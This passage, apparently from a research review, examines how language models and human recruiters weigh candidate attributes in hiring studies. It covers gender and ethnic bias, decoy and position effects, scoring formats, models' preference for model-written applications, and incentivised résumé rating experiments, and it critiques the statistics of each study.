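The gap nearly vanished when the models rated the same CVs one at a time. Women averaged 8.65 out of 10 and men 8.61. Rozado reports that no single model's gap was significant after correcting for multiple tests. This seems inconsistent with the overall t-statistic of 16.14. If every model rated the same number of CVs, at least one of the 22 must have had a t-statistic of 3.4 or more, which would still be significant after the correction. The tests for individual models may have used averages instead of single ratings.

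The results probably differ between formats because a slight preference can decide a choice between two nearly equal candidates but will rarely move a rating by a whole point. If so, forced choices mostly show how the model breaks ties.

Castleman and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined in 98% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%. When the researchers removed that option, the models generally picked White men least often. GPT-5's selection rates were nearly equal across groups, but Claude Sonnet 4's were not. An employer would therefore seldom see Claude's preference unless they forced it to choose.

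### When a third candidate changes the choice

With three candidates, the logit model gives A's chance as

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C))

Dividing P(A) by P(B) leaves exp(V_A − V_B), so the odds between two candidates do not depend on who else has applied. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If A and B each have a 50% chance and a weak candidate C then enters with a 10% chance, A and B should each fall to 45%.

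People often violate this rule. In the *attraction effect*, adding a third candidate who is clearly worse than candidate A, but not clearly worse than candidate B, makes people more likely to choose A. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested for the same effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old.

In one of their tasks, the model hires a nurse, and the prompt describes two kinds of experience as equally important.

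| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 years | 6 years |
| B (competitor) | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

Candidate C is a decoy that A beats on both counts and B beats on only one. The researchers measured how often each model chose A with and without C on the list, using every order of the candidates. Across six jobs, adding C made both models more likely to choose A, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. When the researchers gave C the same degree as A, the effect appeared there too.

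A rise in A's chance violates both the logit model and a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Fixed weights with independent noise cannot produce such a rise, even if the noise follows a different bell curve.

With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender, although the decoy's gender should have been irrelevant. With GPT-4, changing the decoy's gender made no consistent difference. A prompt warning that explained the attraction effect did not reliably reduce it in either model.

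Valkanova and Yordanov point out that decoys can arise by accident, for example when a database holds both an old and a current CV for the same person. Applicants could also exploit the effect by sending in a second, weaker CV. But the candidates tested were described by little more than two numbers each, which makes it obvious when one dominates another. Dominance is harder to see in full résumés, so the effect may be smaller there.

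Studies of newer models cover other kinds of choice. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on sorting texts into categories. Every added option shifted the odds between the original two, but in the opposite direction from the attraction effect. An option resembling the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which shifted the odds towards the right one. Adding a near-copy of an option changed the top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5 to 6% for other additions.

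*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that larger models and models that reason before answering are not consistently less sensitive to the other options. In two of the Qwen models, reasoning significantly increased this sensitivity. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that advances in models have removed the problem from hiring. But the direction of the effect could differ from the 2024 result, so a second, similar CV might hurt an applicant instead of helping.

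*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a simple test an employer can run, in which a model ranks candidates A, B and C, then A, B and D. If A ranks above B in one list and below B in the other, the model's weights depend on which other candidates are in the list, and weights estimated from pairs may not predict its choices from longer lists.

### Scoring and ranking

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the Malt experiment as a ranking task, in which the model ranked random groups of three freelancers for the same brief. Skill match became by far the most important attribute, while experience and platform reputation lost much of their weight. Female and Arabic names, education, former employer and industry all gained weight. The researchers suggest that these minor attributes help the model distinguish between otherwise similar candidates, and warn that ranking may amplify biases that look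 negligible in scores.

The ranking prompt printed in the paper is a copy of the scoring prompt. It contains a single profile and asks for a score out of 10. This is probably an editing mistake, but readers cannot tell how the ranking request was worded or whether the model could declare a tie.

The comparison also uses *normalised weights*, which divide the absolute size of each coefficient by the sum of all of them, so an attribute's share can rise even if its own effect stays the same. If three coefficients are 2, 1 and 0.05, the last has a share of 1.6%. If the first then falls to 0.5, the share of the last rises to 3.2%. Using absolute sizes also gives a positive share to attributes that have no effect, because random error makes their estimated coefficients slightly positive or slightly negative. If the ranking estimates were less precise than the scoring ones, names would appear to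 gain weight even if the model ignored them.

Ranks also record the order of candidates but not the distance between them. A freelancer with one year of experience lost 2.25 points in the scoring task, but a candidate in a group of three can fall at most two places. This limit makes large effects look closer in size to small ones. It should still leave the attributes in roughly the same order, so it cannot easily explain why skills overtook experience. The change in the weight on skills is therefore more convincing than the change in the weight on names.

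Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether ranking applicants changes how models treat Black and White names. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran had five newer models rank four job applications at a time, with ties allowed. The models always tied applications that differed only in the applicants' names or only in a hobby.

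The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality and balanced them so that each group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. Black and White names then differed by 0.008 places on average, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to +0.060. The reversal did not appear in hiring. This is compatible with Rozado's result for gender, because Rozado's models had to choose between closely matched candidates, while Vohra and Ravikiran's could call a tie.

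### How finely the format separates candidates

Roy and colleagues tested their six response formats on four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They wrote 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 Indian job descriptions, some without required qualifications and some with additional preferred ones. Evaluating each of the 210 résumés 20 times with each model makes 16,800 evaluations. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the average judgement fell after the researchers removed one required qualification.

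| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 11 | 14 |

As with names, a missing qualification changes a shortlist decision only if it moves the applicant's score across the model's cut-off. MiniMax shortlisted every version of the backend engineer's résumé, even the one that lacked three requirements and scored 59.5. Its yes-or-no answers corresponded best to a cut-off of 53. A study that recorded only those answers would have given the three requirements a weight of zero for this résumé.

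The table makes the 100-point scale look somewhat better than it is. Almost any edit will change an average score slightly, and about half of these changes would be decreases even if the model ignored the qualification. The fair benchmark for that column is therefore closer to 7 jobs than to 0. A result of 11 out of 14 is suggestive, but only results of 12 or more are clearly better than chance.

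Scores aren't comparable between models, even on a finer scale. The cut-offs that best matched each model's own shortlist decisions were 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. A score of 60 would therefore usually mean "shortlist" from MiniMax or Nemotron and "reject" from the other two.

The same model can also give inconsistent results in different formats. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, MiniMax's scores fell in 13 of the 14 jobs. But when it filled in a checklist of qualifications, it detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek. An employer who uses MiniMax's checklist to explain its scores would often see a qualification marked as met when its absence had lowered the score.

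### The order of the candidates

In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. Being listed first raised a candidate's odds of being chosen by 74%, while having a woman's name raised them by 32%. Twenty-one of the 22 models favoured the first CV and one favoured the second.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first, and Roy and colleagues infer that these models were more likely to choose the weaker résumé when it came second. That does not follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

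In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. Wang and colleagues found almost no average effect of order, but opposite preferences could cancel out in an average over 20 models. These studies don't establish a general rule about which position is best, so an employer would have to test the particular model and prompt.

Researchers usually present each pair in both orders or randomise the order, which stops position from favouring one group, but position still affects the estimated weights. Suppose a qualification adds 1 to the log-odds of being chosen, which gives the better candidate a 73% chance if order is irrelevant. If being listed first adds another 2, the better candidate wins 95% of the time when listed first and 27% when listed second, for an average of 61%. Fitting an equation without a term for position would then give the qualification a weight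 of about 0.45, less than half its real value.

Researchers can correct for order effects by including position in the equation and fitting each model separately, since different models can favour different positions. Wang and colleagues did both for their meta-analysis. Its estimate for women, 0.123, is only slightly larger than the pooled 0.119, so order effects probably did not shrink their pooled estimate much. Balancing the order in an experiment does not help an applicant, though, because an employer who runs the comparison once gives each candidate a single position.

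### Choosing the better candidate when the answer is known

The experiments so far measure how models weigh attributes, while Castleman and colleagues tested whether models choose correctly. They used 186 job descriptions to generate résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three requirements to make a weaker candidate, or added preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. The stronger candidate has all the weaker one's qualifications and more, so any screener that gives every qualification a positive weight should choose the stronger one, whatever the sizes of the weights.

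The table gives results for six of the nine models, averaged over the two models that wrote the résumés. The last column combines the published accuracy and error rates to estimate how often each model picked the weaker candidate across all pairs.

| Model | Correct, one difference | Correct, three differences | Picked the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | about 18% |
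| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | about 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | about 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | under 1% |

The models could decline to choose, and they made most of their errors by doing so. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B was correct less often than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but the smaller model picked the weaker candidate far more often. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, although picking the weaker candidate is worse for the stronger applicant than a tie that a recruiter then reviews.

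Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when the researchers based the test on anonymised real résumés for software engineers, though the models kept roughly the same ranking. Accuracy on the generated résumés therefore probably overstates how well these models would do in practice.

The "right answer" also depends on the assumption that each added qualification matters. Roy and colleagues, who built their résumés the same way, asked 15 people with expertise in the relevant fields to compare the pairs. They agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgements, even though the form highlighted the edited text. Some of the models' ties may therefore reflect differences that human experts would also consider unimportant.

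Castleman and colleagues argue that a model that passes such tests on pairs can reliably rank a whole pool of applicants. This holds only if each applicant has everything the next one has and more. Choosing between real applicants usually involves trade-offs, such as more experience against a closer match in skills. To rank such applicants, a model needs weights with sensible sizes as well as the right signs, but a test in which one candidate is better in every respect checks only the signs.

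## Signals carried by the wording of an application

The weights in the previous sections are for attributes that researchers listed in advance. A language model also processes the rest of an application, including the choice of verbs and the order of the achievements. The Malt equation fitted the model's scores well, but only for profiles that differed in the listed attributes. Real applicants with the same record describe it in different ways, and the equation has no term for these differences. An audit that changes only the name can't measure their effect either, because both applications in a pair have the same wording.

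Researchers can measure the effect of wording by holding a candidate's facts fixed and varying who or what writes them up:

effect of writer A instead of B = average of [ *f*(facts written up by A, job) − *f*(same facts written up by B, job) ]

This is an implicit weight on an overall writing style. Comparing two texts isolates the effect of wording only if both contain the same facts, which is hard to guarantee because writers also choose what to leave out.

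### Résumés rewritten by a model

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common. Several models, all now old, rewrote each résumé and then judged the results. Most showed *self-preference*, favouring their own version over the human one. After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues estimated this bias at 67 to 82% for the major models.

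These percentages are probably differences between two rates, not the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own résumé. The paper counts DeepSeek-V3's 28% against GPT-4o as a preference for its own text, but choosing its own text in only 28% of comparisons would show the opposite preference. If the percentages are differences and there were no ties, a bias of 82% means that a model chose its own version about 91% of the time.

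A model that prefers its own résumés to human-written ones may be favouring its own writing or model-written text in general. Comparisons between models suggest that the general preference accounts for much of the effect. GPT-4o had one of the strongest biases against human text but showed no consistent preference between its own résumés and other models'. DeepSeek-V3, however, favoured its own résumés over those of two other models.

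In simulated hiring rounds covering 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If a human-written résumé had a 20% chance, one written with the employer's model would have a 25 to 32% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. But a candidate who used a different model might have gained almost as much.

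Privacy International's July 2026 investigation, *Humanless Resources*, found that two commercial recruitment platforms also scored generic model-written CVs above human-written ones, even though the model-written CVs lacked obvious information.

### Eleven writers and nine screeners

If most applicants use a language model, which model they use could matter more than whether they use one. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) paired each of ten real job descriptions, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, with 50 real CVs. The 25 CVs closest in meaning to the job description formed a "high-fit" group and the other 25 a "moderate-fit" group. None of the people whose CVs were used had applied for the job.

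Eleven models each wrote one cover letter per candidate, for a total of 5,500. The prompt set a length of 350 to 400 words and required the model to leave out anything it was unsure about and end every letter with "Sincerely, Alexis". Nine of the models, which run on their developers' servers, also served as screeners. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, can run on an ordinary laptop and only wrote letters. The screeners gave separate scores from 1 to 10 for the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together.

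Each candidate had eleven letters, so the researchers could compare a letter's score with the same screener's average for that candidate. When screeners saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, those by GPT-4o-mini 0.44 above and those by Llama-3.1-8B 0.53 below. When screeners also saw the CV, the highest-scoring letters were those by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each only 0.12 points above average, and those by GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.05 below. For comparison, high-fit candidates scored 2.12 points more than moderate-fit ones in this condition.

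The writers may have differed in which facts they included as well as in style. When the screener sees only the letter, a writer that mentions more of the candidate's relevant qualifications should score higher. Once the screener also has the CV, that advantage should shrink, as GPT-4o-mini's did. The gaps might also have shrunk because the letter was a smaller part of what the screener read.

The two laptop models stayed at the bottom in both conditions. Pagan and colleagues see this as a disadvantage for applicants who cannot pay for better tools. They acknowledge that these models are also much smaller than the others, so size may explain the result rather than where the models run. Applicants without a subscription can also use the free versions of commercial chatbots.

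The study reports self-preference as how far a model scored its own letters above its average. Part of that gap is shared, because the other screeners also scored those letters above their averages. The table separates the shared part from the rest for the screeners that had both documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Gap for its own letters | Gap the other eight gave them | Difference |
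|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored its own letters hardly higher than the other models did. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 may have slightly favoured its own letters, because it scored them almost exactly the same as competing letters, while the other screeners tended to score them lower than the competing ones.

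Pagan and colleagues also simulated shortlisting 25 of 50 candidates. They ranked the candidates by each screener's scores for the CV alone, then gave everyone in the top half a letter by one writer and everyone in the bottom half a letter by another. In the worst combination, with Llama-3.1-8B writing for the top half and DeepSeek V3.2 for the bottom half, 1.8 of the top 25 lost their places, in addition to the two or so who lost them even when everyone used the same writer.

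In a real pool, strong and weak candidates alike would use a mix of tools, so the effect would probably be smaller. The displaced candidates were also not clearly qualified. High-fit candidates averaged 4.83 with both documents, and in the scoring guide 4 to 6 means relevant background but too little specific experience.

### Why a style coefficient is hard to interpret

To explain the ranking of writers, Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each letter, including its length, number of commas, readability, emotional tone and similarity in meaning to the job advertisement. For each screener they fitted a *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise

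Σ (score − predicted score)² + λ · Σ*ₖ* β*ₖ*²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty helps when features overlap, because ordinary regression can then give one feature a very large positive weight and a similar feature a very large negative one. Ridge regression tends to divide the effect between them instead.

When screeners saw only the letter, its similarity to the job advertisement had by far the largest weight. Letters one standard deviation more similar to the advertisement scored about 0.83 points higher, compared with 0.30 points for letters one standard deviation more readable. All nine screeners gave lower scores to letters with more paragraphs.

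The proposed explanation for a writer's advantage multiplies each feature's weight by how far the writer's letters depart from the average on that feature. GPT-4o-mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations more similar to the job advertisement than average. Multiplying this by the weight on similarity, 0.83, gives 0.49 points, close to the actual advantage of 0.44. The same calculation with a model's own weights is meant to explain self-preference. GPT-4o-mini's own weight on similarity was 0.60, the lowest of the nine screeners, but similarity still added about 0.36 points to its scores for its own letters. This bonus reflects how GPT-4o-mini writes, since every other screener gave similarity more weight.

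These weights are weaker causal evidence than those from a factorial experiment. The researchers assigned a writer to each letter but only measured the letter's style, so the coefficients may be confounded.

The candidate's quality is one likely source. The high-fit CVs were designed to be closer to the job description, so letters based on them will tend to be closer too. Almost every writer also wrote more readable letters for high-fit candidates, by up to 0.8 standard deviations, and those letters scored 1.89 points higher on average. If the difference in readability were 0.4 standard deviations, a regression on readability alone would give a coefficient of about 0.19 even if the screeners ignored readability. Pagan and colleagues describe no term for the candidate in their regression, so better candidates probably account for some of the 0.83 and the 0.30.

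It is also unclear what holding the other features fixed would mean. The readability formula uses average sentence length and syllables per word, so the word count, sentence count and average word length already in the regression nearly determine readability. Its coefficient describes a change in readability while those three stay the same, which hardly any edit to a letter could achieve.

Pagan and colleagues then tested whether anything else about the writer affected the screeners' scores. When the screeners were given both documents, the job, the screener and the screener's score for the CV together explained 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 91.1%, and adding the text features instead raised it to 91.0%. They conclude that the measured features account for nearly all of the writer's effect.

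The same result would appear if the features merely identified the writer. GPT-5, for example, used 44 commas per letter on average, while the next-highest writer used 30, so the number of commas is almost enough to identify a GPT-5 letter. A regression could give commas a weight because of something else GPT-5 does. A stricter test would fit the weights on ten writers and predict the scores of the eleventh.

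Researchers can get closer to a causal estimate by editing only one feature of a letter, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with factors such as Spanish. This works for paragraph breaks but less well for similarity to the job advertisement, because making a letter sound more like the advertisement usually adds a claim about the applicant. Such a letter may score higher because of the claimed qualification, which is what an employer would want.

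### Gender in generated résumés

Wording can also carry information about who the applicant is. *Automating inequality?*, a study by Bocconi University researchers published in *PNAS* in November 2026, examined this. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Language models would write and screen CVs after being told that the applicant was a woman, told that the applicant was a man, or not told the applicant's gender.

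Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 US occupations, 35,280 in total. According to a Russian news report on the study (Antipov 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*), résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-5 described ideal candidates among young Italian graduates. The model used more emotional and empathetic adjectives for women and more strategic and analytical ones for men, but the job titles it suggested did not differ significantly by gender.

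The Bocconi researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to predict from the remaining text whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man. The program was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two equal groups.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), this figure applies to the experimental texts and not to real applicants' résumés. The experiment also did not fully hold the facts in the résumés constant. When the researchers supplied detailed education and experience, the differences between the résumés shrank, so some of the 81% probably came from content that the models had made up. A model would have less to make up if an applicant gave it a full work history.

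The models then scored the résumés. In occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, women scored higher by about the same amount. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero. Small differences in scores had a larger effect on selection. In a simulated first screening for the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower.

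Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI who commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), suggests that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It can explain why some audits found no gap, but not the overall preference for women found by Rozado and by Wang and colleagues. That preference may partly result from their use of forced choices.

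The gap between a woman's résumé and a man's has two parts, which the researchers separated by changing the stated gender on the same document:

total gap = [ *f*(her text, "woman") − *f*(his text, "woman") ] + [ *f*(his text, "woman") − *f*(his text, "man") ]

The first bracket is the effect of wording and the second is the effect of the label. Both contributed, but a paired audit measures only the effect of the label.

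Which gender a language model favours can depend on the occupation, even when only the applicant's name and stated gender change. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built over 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market and had a language model score them, switching only those two details. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for jobs such as truck driver, while men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary teaching. According to the Bocconi study, the applicant's writing tool can also put a gendered signal into the text before the employer's model processes it.

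### What is left after deleting the names

Deleting names and pronouns from an application leaves wording that can still signal the applicant's demographic attributes. Gaebler and colleagues found this problem in real teaching applications, so it is not limited to generated text.

The remaining wording can affect scores in two ways. A screener might infer the applicant's gender and treat women differently, or it might give less credit for helping colleagues than for leading them, without inferring gender. The evidence that wording matters comes from the separate comparison of scores. The program's 81% accuracy does not show that a screener does either, because the researchers trained the program specifically to find gender.

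A scoring gap between men and women could partly remain after names are removed if the screener infers sex from wording. Suppose a screener deducts 1 point from every applicant it classifies as a woman, and that without names it classifies applicants as accurately as the researchers' program, with equal error rates for both sexes. It would then deduct the point from 81% of women and 19% of men. The average gap would fall from 1 point to 0.62, and the misclassified men would also lose a point.

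Attempts to reduce bias in the models have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17 to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. In the Bocconi study, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, even in occupations where women already had an advantage.

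## How recruiters' own weights are measured

Studies of recruiters, like studies of language models, vary the attributes of invented candidates. A model can score hundreds of thousands of applications, but recruiters will rate a few dozen at most, and they need a reason to take part and to answer honestly.

### What surveys and callbacks miss

Asking recruiters what they value is unreliable because they can call experience, skills, price and reputation all very important without choosing between them, and they have little reason to admit to preferring one sex or ethnic group.

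Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, studied 72 employers who hired graduates of the University of Pennsylvania. More than 90% said that increasing gender and racial diversity played a part in their hiring. But the employers looking for science and engineering graduates rated candidates with a white woman's or a minority man's name about half a point out of 10 lower than comparable white men. A general statement about diversity would not have revealed either gap. That group had only 21 employers, and the result for minority men is only marginally significant after correction for testing two groups of employers.

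Correspondence studies avoid this problem because employers don't know that anyone is studying them. But a callback depends on more than interest in the candidate. Pursuing a candidate takes time, so an employer will do it only if

*p* · *v* > *c*

where *v* is the value of hiring the candidate, *p* is the chance that the candidate would accept and *c* is the cost of pursuing them. Suppose *c* is 4. An outstanding candidate with a value of 10 and a 30% chance of accepting comes to 3 and gets no call. A decent one with a value of 6 and an 80% chance comes to 4.8 and does. Someone who saw only the callbacks would conclude that the employer prefers weaker candidates.

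Employers may be less likely to call back candidates who they think would turn down the job. Kessler and colleagues suggest that this explains why employers in earlier studies called back unemployed candidates more often than employed ones, even though long unemployment put them off. A gap in callbacks between two groups is still evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from lower interest and how much from doubt that the candidate would accept.

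### Incentivised résumé rating

Kessler and colleagues designed a method that measures interest and expected acceptance separately and does not deceive employers. They call it *incentivised résumé rating*. It worked as follows:

1. The university's careers office invited employers to try a new tool for finding candidates. The invitation mentioned research but gave it little prominence.
2. Each employer chose whether to see candidates from business, social sciences and humanities, or from science, engineering and mathematics.
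3. The software built 40 résumés from pieces of real ones, and drew the grade average, internships, skills and name at random. The employer knew that the candidates were invented.
4. The employer rated each résumé twice from 1 to 10, first for interest in hiring the candidate, assuming they would accept, and then for how likely they were to accept.
5. The researchers estimated the employer's preferences from the ratings and sent the résumés of ten real students who matched them.

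The ten résumés were the employers' only reward for about half an hour of work. Careless or dishonest ratings would get an employer worse matches, and employers who did not want matches had no reason to take part. Wharton, the business school where the researchers work, says this incentive distinguishes the method from an ordinary survey.

The incentive does not cover race or gender, because the researchers ignored both when they picked the ten students. An employer who wanted only men therefore gained nothing by rating women lower. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that employers may have guessed this.

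One extra grade point (from 3.0 to 4.0, for instance) raised recruiters' interest by about 2.2 points on a 10-point scale. An internship at a prestigious firm added 0.9 points and a second internship 0.5. A summer job as a waiter or cashier added 0.15, which was not statistically significant. This puts students who need to earn money in the summer at a disadvantage.

Across all 72 employers, interest in candidates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Employers did rate white women about a quarter of a point less likely to accept a job. The estimates for minority men and women were also negative, but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If employers act on such beliefs, white women would get fewer callbacks in a correspondence study even though employers are just as interested in them.

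Ratings also let researchers compare different cut-offs for a callback. Kessler and colleagues treated each rating from 1 to 10 as a possible cut-off and compared how many candidates with and without an attribute would reach it. A prestigious internship helped at every cut-off, most of all in the middle of the scale. A degree from Wharton helped in the middle but made no difference at 9 or 10, so a study of very selective employers would probably have missed its effect.

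The method depends on showing employers candidates they might hire. When the researchers repeated the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, the weight on grades fell to about an eighth of its size at the University of Pennsylvania. Employers gave a third of the résumés the lowest possible rating. Many required a particular degree, such as civil engineering, and had no interest in candidates without it, even those with high grades. In the second round at Pittsburgh, the weight on grades was 0.94 for candidates with a suitable degree and close to zero for the rest. The measured weight on an attribute can therefore be small even when employers care about it, if the profiles are irrelevant to them.

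### Recruiters on a freelance platform

Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, applied the method on one of Europe's largest freelance platforms. They do not name the platform, but one of them works at Malt. In late 2025, the platform emailed recruiters who had recently contacted a freelancer and invited them to help improve its matching. The researchers kept 348 recruiters after excluding those who averaged less than ten seconds per profile.

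To avoid the problem at Pittsburgh, the researchers first had each recruiter choose one of nine job categories, such as mobile development or translation, and list the skills they needed. Every profile the recruiter saw had those skills. The researchers drew the other attributes independently: daily rate, years of experience, one or two described past jobs, former employers, degree, platform history, availability, and a name with a matching blurred photograph. In most job categories, at least three-quarters of the profiles had names of European origin, and the rest had Middle Eastern or North African names.

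Each recruiter rated 25 profiles from 1 to 10 on how interested they were in the candidate and how likely they thought the candidate was to accept an offer. The question about interest included the instruction "Suppose that they would accept an offer if you contacted them." Recruiters received €50, a chance to win €1,000, and recommendations of five real freelancers based partly on their ratings.

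### What the fixed effects remove

The researchers fit this equation to the 8,692 usable ratings:

R*ᵢₚ* = Σ*ₖ* β*ₖ* · x*ᵢₚₖ* + α*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢₚ*

R*ᵢₚ* is recruiter *i*'s rating of profile *p*, x*ᵢₚₖ* are the profile's attributes, and β*ₖ* are the weights. The term α*ᵢ* is a *participant fixed effect*, a separate baseline for each recruiter. Including it gives the same weights as subtracting each recruiter's averages from their ratings and from the attributes they saw.

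Suppose a lenient recruiter gives 9 to profiles that describe two past jobs and 7 to those that describe one, while a strict recruiter gives 5 and 3. Both put a weight of 2 on the second description. The lenient recruiter happens to see one profile with two descriptions and three with one, and the strict recruiter sees the reverse. Profiles with two descriptions then average (9 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 6, and those with one average (7 + 7 + 7 + 3) / 4 = 6. Pooling the ratings therefore gives the second description a weight of 0, but comparing profiles within each recruiter gives the correct weight of 2.

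Fixed effects remove everything that stays the same across one recruiter's ratings, including their firm, the kind of job and the skills they asked for. They do not remove differences between recruiters in the weights themselves or in how widely they spread their ratings. Because of the difference in spread, a recruiter who uses the whole scale influences the average weights more than one who stays between 5 and 7.

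Recruiters can differ greatly in how leniently they rate applicants. In the Pennsylvania study, the equation explained 18% of the variation in ratings without employer fixed effects and 48% with them. With random assignment, these differences mostly add noise to the estimated weights. When Deschamps and colleagues replaced the recruiter baselines with one baseline per job category, the weight on a first completed job changed only from 0.23 to 0.26, and its standard error rose from 0.070 to 0.083.

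### What the recruiters weighted

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which are 1.97 points for interest and 1.53 for expected acceptance. Estimates in brackets are not significant at the 5% level. Some figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Difference between profiles | Interest in hiring | Expected acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rate €300 higher | −0.24 | −0.26 |
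| First completed job on the platform | +0.12 | (+0.06) |
| More completed jobs (25th to 75th percentile) | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Reputation badge | +0.12 | (+0.03) |
| More years of experience (25th to 75th percentile) | +0.14 | (0.00) |
| Second described job | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Master's degree | (+0.03) | (−0.03) |
| Prestigious former employers | (+0.04) | −0.08 |
| Available full-time | (+0.01) | +0.07 |
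| Woman | (+0.01) | (+0.03) |
| Middle Eastern or North African origin | (−0.01) | (−0.05) |

A second job description on a freelancer's profile raised recruiters' interest as much as a €300 difference in daily rate lowered it. The researchers had told recruiters that the profile showed only a sample of the freelancer's experience, so a second description did not necessarily mean a longer career. It may have helped because it gave recruiters more information to judge the freelancer by.

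The average effect of the daily rate combines two opposite effects. At the end of the experiment, recruiters stated their budget for their next hire. An extra €100 a day raised interest by 0.21 points among profiles within budget and lowered it by 0.43 points among profiles over budget. Recruiters also rated more expensive freelancers as more competent. Both results suggest that recruiters treat price as a signal of quality as long as they can afford it. However, the budget analysis includes only recruiters with a usable budget figure, and seeing the profiles may have influenced the budgets they stated.

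Deschamps and colleagues convert the other weights into money by dividing them by the weight on price, which is −0.215 points per €100 after adjusting for perceived competence. A first completed job is then worth about €108 a day (0.232 / 0.215 · €100), or over €2,000 for a month of full-time work. Without the adjustment, the weight on price is −0.154 and the same job is worth about €150 a day. The adjusted version is not clearly better, because recruiters rated competence after seeing the whole profile, and already liking a candidate may have led them to rate that candidate as more competent.

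A master's degree and prestigious employers had little effect on recruiters' average interest, and the intervals rule out benefits of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. Effects on the chance of a very high rating can differ from effects on the average. Prestigious employers made a very high rating more likely, while a first completed job had almost no effect on that chance.

### Weights for different groups

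Recruiters were about equally interested in freelancers of European and of Middle Eastern or North African origin. The difference was −0.015 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to +0.09. They judged freelancers of Middle Eastern or North African origin slightly less likely to accept an offer, by 0.075 points, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

Deschamps and colleagues write that the lower expected acceptance seems to come entirely from recruiters who say diversity matters less to them. The gap was −0.145 points in that half of the sample and −0.018 in the other half. But the difference between these gaps, 0.127 points, has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could explain it.

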